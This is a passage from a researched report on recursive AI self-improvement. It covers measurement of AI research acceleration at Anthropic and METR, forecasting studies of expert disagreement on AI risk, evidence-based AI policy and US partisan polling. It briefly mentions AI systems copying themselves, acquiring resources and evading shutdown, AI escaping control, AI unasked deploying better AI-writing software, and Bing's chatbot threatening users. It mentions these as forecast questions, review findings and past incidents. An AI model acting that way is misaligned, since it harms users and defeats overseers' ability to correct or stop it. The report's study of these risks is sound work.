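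In the public version of its risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

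Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one if acceleration is itself the danger. METR reported his argument without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

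The assessment can therefore persuade only people who already trust METR. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence is stronger than what was published. A reader who suspects the company of exaggerating could assume that the unpublished evidence is weaker, and the published text does not show who is right. Mowshowitz also reports that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which helps METR's credibility.

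Companies could disclose more without publishing research secrets. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly share, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. Mowshowitz goes further and supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

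### What AI agents can do on research tasks

Evidence about individual tasks is less restricted, because outsiders can test public models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The model may take much less than ten hours, but its work still needs checking because it fails about half the time.

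*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete doubled about every four months on METR's original chart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in November with tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

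The main objection to such results is that benchmarks mostly cover tasks a computer can check. These are also the easiest tasks to train models on, because a program can score millions of attempts. No program can quickly score the choice of a research direction, which may take months to show results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers and businesspeople share the time-horizon chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work, though the chart is about software engineering. Even within software, the people who maintain projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, according to METR's *Notes*.

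METR has tried to meet the objection by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the gap may be closing. Anthropic has compared the decisions Claude makes in AI research with those of its own researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models.

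*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) covers a September post in which OpenAI described how it uses AI to speed up its research. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coding tools internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But the figure measures an input to AI-assisted work, not its output, and the share may have been very small to begin with.

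Evidence about more open-ended research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite two papers on it. *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that people rated AI-generated ideas highly compared with human ones. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Highly rated ideas may still not work when tested, and four attempts are too few to establish how often agents fail.

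Agents could double the pace of research even if they were poor at invention, because people can supply the ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. This kind of acceleration is real, but it depends on human researchers, so it is weaker evidence for RSI as Anthropic defines it, which requires full autonomy.

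### Why researchers' own estimates mislead

Before outsiders could see internal data, the usual way to measure a speed-up was to ask researchers how much AI helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) showed the weakness of this approach in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In this METR trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is only of historical interest, but the developers' error is still relevant because companies continue to cite estimates of this kind.

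Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be honest, because some of the tasks people finish faster with AI may have little value.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having no AI but technical employees who could each work four hours for every hour that passed, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely. By October, informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat gave an average of about twelvefold, while METR's estimate for the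 company's models was twofold.

These figures could both be right. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work of producing a model twelve times as fast and leaves the rest, including the wait for training runs, unchanged. The 60% shrinks to 5% of the original time and the other 40% remains, so the whole process takes 45% as long. The company then produces models only 2.2 times as fast, even though its staff are right about the speedup in most of their own work.

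Surveys can also make the risk look too small. Anthropic's February risk report cited a survey to support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey was weak evidence for it, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

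Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but researchers disagree about what the counts mean. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold, but the company itself thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the rise still implies AI has more than doubled individual researchers' output, provided each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR reject the argument's assumptions.

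### When a speed-up sustains itself

Even a perfect measurement of the current pace would leave open whether the acceleration will continue by itself. Economists study that question with a model of innovation in which the growth of a technology depends on how advanced it already is and how much research people put into it:

growth rate of A = k × A^(−b) × R^l

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A halves the computing power needed to reach a given capability. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and l measures how strongly extra effort speeds up the search.

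While people do the research, a company has to keep increasing research effort, R, to offset the growing difficulty. If AI supplies the effort, so that R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(l − b), and progress accelerates only if l exceeds b. The same condition makes r greater than 1 in Ord's equation, because r = 1 + l − b.

If b = 1 and l = 2, the growth rate is proportional to A, so it doubles whenever A doubles. If the first doubling takes time T, the next takes T/2 and the one after that T/4. These times add up to 2T, so in the model A would become infinite in finite time, although physical limits would stop real growth first. If b = 1 and l = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

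Past data give a rough estimate of l/b. When progress is steady, growth in effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so l/b equals the growth rate of software efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (R). Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1 and puts AI progress on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. The outcome then depends on whether AI's contribution to research rises in proportion to software efficiency.

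By one estimate, AI progress would hold a steady pace if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The same analysis puts the actual gain at about 9% a point, by spreading the fourfold improvement that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. In the model, doubling software efficiency has to double research effort for progress to hold a steady pace. At 9% a point, it would increase research effort by about half.

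The estimate may be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but an average over more than a year would not show any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The result depends just as much on their assumption about past progress. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, low enough that the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, described the calculation as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

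### What a shortage of computing power would change

So far the model has a single quantity for research effort, but testing an idea also requires chips. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing power and a company could not get more chips, additional AI researchers would only lengthen the queue for experiments, and R would stop growing. Each improvement would still make the next one harder to find, so with b = 1 every doubling would take twice as long as the one before, even if l = 2.

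| Case, with b = 1 | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies the effort, l = 2 | T | T/2 | T/4 |
| AI supplies the effort, l = 1 | T | T | T |
| AI supplies the effort, l = 0.5 | T | 1.4T | 2T |
| Computing power holds effort constant, any l | T | 2T | 4T |

In practice, the shortage probably wouldn't stop research effort from growing, because better AI researchers could choose more informative experiments or learn the same thing from smaller ones. But effort would grow more slowly than software efficiency. If effort (R) rose as A^0.4, for example, where A is software efficiency, progress would accelerate only if 0.4 × l > b. With l = 2 and b = 1, the left side is 0.8, so progress would slow down.

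Researchers do not know how far AI labour can replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of a model to data from four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In the first version, labour could substitute for computing power, which favours an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models, they found that laboratories needed both together, which makes such an explosion unlikely.

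In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws on METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic could not have roughly doubled its pace of research through extra labour if a shortage of computing power already held research back severely. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the argument that computing power is a bottleneck, though a shortage could still appear later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which extra research labour cannot replace. Davidson now expects AI to automate its own research much sooner than he previously did, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

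An acceleration could also end because AI improves only some parts of the process. For example, if the software that runs the chips already uses half their capacity, better software can at most double what they do. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI cannot improve hold back the rest.

### How each side uses the results

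People who expect RSI soon cite the doubled pace, the 80% share that METR attributes to AI and the lack of obvious bottlenecks. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. Sceptics can cite the 1.4 estimate for all developers, the AI-designed evaluations that nobody at METR found useful and the 9% return, which falls short of 15%. Most of these results are compatible, because the evidence for rapid acceleration comes mainly from checkable work, while the evidence against it concerns open-ended research and the strength of the feedback loop. The sceptics' evidence may go out of date sooner, since time horizons double every few months and one generation's failure is a poor guide to how the next will perform. Extrapolations of the current pace are weak for a different reason, because they assume the feedback instead of measuring it.

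Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why the pace of AI progress is an unreliable guide to whether gains will keep growing. His model compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. If the ratio of the first to the second is above one, gains grow from one generation of models to the next, and if it is below one, they fade. Extra money, staff or chips can speed up research without changing the ratio. A company can therefore progress rapidly with a ratio below one, while another whose ratio has just passed one may show no unusual acceleration for some time.

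A single measurement of how much AI speeds up a company's research can't show whether the speedup will grow. Two companies could both be working at twice their old pace today. At one, AI has taken over the coding and the pace will stay where it is, while at the other, each new model speeds up research more than the last and the pace will reach three times the old rate within a year. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to repeat the measurement over several generations of models and separate the effect of AI from that of new staff and chips. They would also need access to more than one company, because in Burtsev's model, improvements that spread between laboratories can make the whole industry's progress self-amplifying even when no single laboratory's progress is.

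## Whether experts who disagree about AI risk converge on shared evidence

The claim that early evidence can prevent polarisation assumes that experts will move towards agreement as results come in. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, has examined this most closely. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023.

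### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree must describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and explained their reasoning well. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the results reflect two opposed camps rather than AI experts in general.

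The participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each held a video call with someone from the other camp. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each camp could list the other's best arguments much as the other camp did.

The two groups still disagreed on the main question, which was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. News from outside the study therefore accounts for a good part of the small convergence.

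This is a poor result for debate, but it doesn't necessarily mean that evidence would fail too. The participants mostly exchanged arguments and, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, learned few new facts about what AI would do. The institute also asked the participants which facts might matter.

### How much a short-term answer would change

The researchers called a question a "crux" if its answer, usually available by 2030, would change someone's forecast for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250. The institute asked everyone for a ten-minute forecast on each of 33 of them and set aside about an hour each for a few questions.

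A good crux has to be both informative and uncertain, since an alarming event that nobody expects is unlikely to change anyone's mind. The study's score, the value of information, combines the two:

value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

A question's value depends on the probability a person gives to each answer and how far that answer would move their forecast of catastrophe. Suppose Alice thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance, and gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be seen copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Seeing this would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and not seeing it would lower her forecast to 15.7%. This question was about as good as the concerned group's better ones, yet learning its answer would be worth only 2% as much to Alice as learning whether the catastrophe happens.

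A related score measures how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For the median pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a "yes" would widen the gap from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. If the two answers are weighted by how likely the pair thought each was, the gap would shrink by about one point on average, or 5%.

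| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk forecast if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk forecast if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
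| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The figures are medians, each taken separately, so a row does not describe any one person. Even so, they count against the expectation that a dramatic demonstration would unite the experts. Most of the expected agreement on the best question comes from the possibility that years pass without dangerous capabilities, which would reassure the concerned group. A dangerous result would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, but only to 1%.

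The event in the second row is close to recursive self-improvement (RSI). Almost everyone agreed that such an event would be a bad sign, but it was the best available crux for only 7 of the 121 possible pairs, compared with 49 for the question about evaluators. The institute also asked whether, by 2030, one party's supporters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority. Both groups gave this a 20% chance, and the median member of each said it would not change their forecast.

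For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics cared most about the views of future superforecasters, and the concerned group about those of alignment researchers. A change of mind among alignment researchers would not have shifted the median sceptic's view. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably took a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply deferring to that colleague. Either way, a consensus among one camp's experts would do little to persuade the other camp.

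Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Sceptics doubted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted real demonstrations, while the concerned group thought past rates of change were a bad guide to something unprecedented.

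These findings deserve limited weight because there were only 22 participants, and people may not know how they would react to events they have only imagined. When the concerned group was asked about two successive AI disasters, its median forecast of catastrophe was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise found that people differ mainly over causes and predictions, not morals. Evidence could in principle settle such differences, although a podcast that invites predictions may not bring out conflicts over values.

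### Forecasts that have come due

In the 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups badly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred.

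Participants in the 2023 study did not expect every breakthrough to change their minds. If AI solved one of the famous mathematical problems on their list by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would barely change and the concerned group's would, if anything, be slightly lower, so the two groups would still disagree about as much as before.

The experts' forecasts about the Olympiad were more accurate than the superforecasters', which is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the next few years but a much weaker reason to trust them more about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record on short-term questions should count towards long-term ones, and the two groups had often agreed about the short term anyway.

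In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 339 experts answer new questions roughly every month for three years. *Introducing LEAP* reports that they expect AI to affect society greatly by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed and scale. The institute later corrected an error in the framing of one question. The fourth round, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, asked about AI speeding up its own development. The eighth, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first to repeat a question from 2025. Repeating questions lets researchers see whether forecasts move together as real evidence arrives, an advantage over the 2023 study, which asked people to imagine their reactions.

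METR and the institute also ran a pilot with eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). They ran it because measurements of AI's research ability were improving but people still disagreed about what they implied. Some expected automated research to transform the economy, and others doubted it. More precise measurement does not resolve that kind of disagreement unless people say beforehand what each result would mean.

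### Agreeing on a test in advance

Two sides agree on a test in advance by defining what they will measure, writing down what each expects, and setting the threshold that separates their predictions. They also name a date and a judge. They have to do all of this before anyone sees the data, because afterwards each side can choose the analysis that suits it.

The feedback claim, that faster AI research leads to still faster research, could be tested this way. One question might be whether, by October 2027, AI alone will make Anthropic's models improve at least 2.5 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's figures for October 2026 imply a multiple of about 1.8. Someone who accepts the feedback claim might predict a multiple of 3 or more, while someone who expects bottlenecks might predict that it will stay near 2.

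The test would be useful only if the sides agreed on its details in advance. METR's estimate depends heavily on assumptions about task difficulty, so they would have to choose one assumption now. They would also need to agree on which models count, how to subtract the effect of extra staff and chips, and how to handle missing data. For example, they could agree that the test is void if Anthropic redacts the figures the judge needs.

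They should also agree on what a result would mean. In the 2023 study, some concerned participants thought it would be bad news if an evaluator caught dangerous capabilities. Others thought it would be reassuring, because it would mean someone was looking carefully and had found the problem in time.

Suppose one person gives the feedback claim an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and both agree that a multiple above 2.5 is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the result is above 2.5, their estimates become 92% and 43% under Bayes' rule, and the gap falls from 60 points to 49. A second, equally strong result a year later would take them to 97% and 69%. These numbers are invented, and a sceptic might reject the three-to-one ratio because a last burst of automated coding could also push the figure up. But the example suggests why a test of the feedback claim could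 narrow disagreement more than the study's best crux. The measurement bears on the claim fairly directly, whereas a catastrophe by 2100 depends on much else.

### What an international assessment adds

Few people will follow a test like this, so most need someone to gather and judge such results. The main body doing this for AI grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists review early drafts. Senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then comment. The writers decide what to accept, and the report recommends no particular policy.

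The team includes people who disagree about RSI and about policy. Tom Davidson, who expects AI to automate its own research fairly soon, worked on the report alongside Sayash Kapoor, who has called it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI. Their participation does not show that they converged, because a disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing group. Where experts differ, the report usually describes the range of opinion or the missing evidence, without counting how many experts hold each view. On jobs, for instance, it says that some economists expect new work to offset losses, while others expect large falls in employment and wages.

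Its summary treats AI research automation in the same way. Between now and 2030, progress might slow, continue at its present rate or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. Davidson and Kapoor can both accept that sentence. A legislator can learn from it that serious people consider acceleration possible, which is useful when someone calls the idea a hoax, but it doesn't help much in choosing between policies. The report also covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it predates METR's findings at Anthropic. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were adding updates between editions.

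Later reviews are similarly cautious about loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the ability to do AI research among those that could help a system escape control. It finds growing evidence of such abilities, but not at a level that would let present systems escape entirely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for such scenarios and recommends more research. The two reviews agree on something more specific than the range of futures in the Safety Report. But evidence that these abilities are growing, though still insufficient for escape, can support either urgency or patience.

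An assessment also has to reach people who did not choose its authors. The Safety Report's list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers and advisers work at American universities. The absence of the United States would make it easy for an American politician to dismiss the report as foreign, even if it doesn't affect the science. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the field's largest research conference host the work instead. The conference would bring more technical expertise, but also more of the industry ties that critics of AI research already complain about.

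### Whether to wait for evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may act too late. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors addressed this in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) and a 2025 follow-up article in *Science*. They argued that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that a risk should meet a high evidential standard before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. The 2023 study gives this view some support, since its organisers knew of no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. A ban based on those forecasts could impose large and lasting costs to prevent a danger that would never have arrived.

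*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a system can work safely for years before it fails badly. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that the 2024 article did not list industry ties held by five of its 17 authors.

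Their solution is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with AI, and scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, give outside assessors access, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence.

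The argument about disclosure is strong for RSI because the company being measured owns the data and redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. The historical parallel is weaker because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings proved right. People facing a false alarm also ask for more evidence, and they are right to. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the 2024 article more carefully, but they don't refute it.

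The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article called for model evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, but say it did not specify what regulators should do about them. In California, the demand for evidence delayed legislation by a year but did not prevent it, an outcome that fits neither side's worst fears. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. He then consulted a group of scholars, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Three months after the report, he signed the transparency law SB 53.

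Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the drawbacks of process rules negligible. Detailed figures on research methods could help rivals go faster, so Casper and colleagues would give full documents to regulators and redacted ones to the public. Citizens who distrust the regulator would still have to rely on its account of what was redacted. A change of government can also end process rules. When President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, Casper and colleagues warned that a proposed requirement for companies to report on their models and computing power might never take effect.

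Neither side's principle specifies how much evidence would justify a strict limit on recursive self-improvement. A standard that counted only an actual loss of control would be useless, because the harm would already have happened. If a rising benchmark score were enough, governments could end up restricting ordinary progress. A law could instead require companies to disclose now how much AI is speeding up their research, and apply tighter limits only if the speed-up passed a stated threshold. Legislators would still have to choose the threshold, and those who feared losing to China more than losing control of AI would choose a higher one.

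## What polls show about party division over AI risk

American voters had begun to divide over AI by party before President Trump called its dangers a hoax on 14 September 2026. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be very worried and to want more regulation, though large majorities of both wanted guardrails. Pollsters mostly ask about AI in general, so their results show how each party's supporters might receive a claim about recursive self-improvement (RSI), not whether they believe it.

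### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the two parties were about equally worried. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Republicans who were more concerned fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025. Among Democrats, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025.

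By the following spring, Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

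YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers the most extreme fear about AI and groups people by ideology, not party. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. In YouGov's latest figures, three years later, the shares are 61% and 44%. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern barely changed. One would expect conservatives' concern to have fallen if they had learned to dismiss the danger.

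The change of president is one likely cause of the wider shift. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers to the same question two years apart. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, this had fallen to 61% of Republicans and risen to 74% of Democrats. Voters trust a government more when their own party runs it, and that probably explains the reversal better than anything people learned about AI in those two years.

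Republicans and Democrats also diverged in their views of AI companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the shares were 53% and 65%. Axios reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of well-known companies, was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point higher in 2024. The gap for Anthropic, which had quarrelled publicly with the administration, was one point. People may be judging each company partly by its relationship with the president, although two companies are too few to establish that.

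These changes came before Anthropic's essay brought RSI to wide attention in June 2026, although some of the rise in worry among liberals may be more recent. An early public test of RSI could still have reached voters before they had a view on that claim, but they were already dividing over AI, its makers and its regulators.

### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

The size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the level of concern being measured. In Quinnipiac's March survey, the gap in the share of people who were "very concerned" was 21 points. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" narrows it to 11 points, with 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans concerned. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from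 AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Headlines about bipartisan concern and about a partisan divide can therefore both be accurate. Strong concern probably matters more politically, since people with mild worries seldom vote on them.

Democrats and Republicans seem to disagree less about how fast AI is developing than about whether that speed is a problem. In a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In March, Quinnipiac had asked something closer to a factual question, whether AI was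 moving faster than people expected, and 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans said yes. The comparison is loose, because the polls were six months apart and people start from different expectations. But it fits the modest version of the early-evidence claim, in which voters roughly agree on how fast AI is developing and still argue about whether to slow it.

Most people still favour slow AI development when pollsters mention a drawback. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which voters chose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose careful development, with majorities "across the board".

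Agreement is broadest on human control of AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is only limited evidence that the public believes AI could escape human control, because someone who thinks it never could may still consider control important.

Polls also find high concern about the danger itself. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second Quinnipiac University Poll survey, published on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when they had to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative,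 and want to slow development rather than stop it.

Democrats and Republicans can agree on a specific policy even when it has significant drawbacks. Researchers at the University of Maryland asked people to judge arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that a ban could give enemies an advantage. Afterwards, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favoured the treaty. Overall support had fallen from 81% in 2024 to 74%, but not along party lines.

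Beliefs about the economy are more partisan. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans surveyed in June–July expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs over ten years. In an earlier survey, in February–March, 45% and 30% expected a negative effect on the economy as a whole. Medical research was the exception. 57% of each party expected AI to help there, so Democrats are not more pessimistic about everything AI does.

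### Rules, and the people who would make them

Questions about regulation produce some of the widest party gaps and some of the narrowest. In Annenberg's spring survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in the summer 80% and 58% did. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough. But *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans think AI needs guardrails.

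The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of this difference. People asked whether the government has done enough, rather than whether AI needs guardrails, are also judging Trump's administration. A Republican can want strict rules and still be reluctant to fault a Republican president for their absence. The reversal in Pew's figures between 2024 and 2026 supports this reading.

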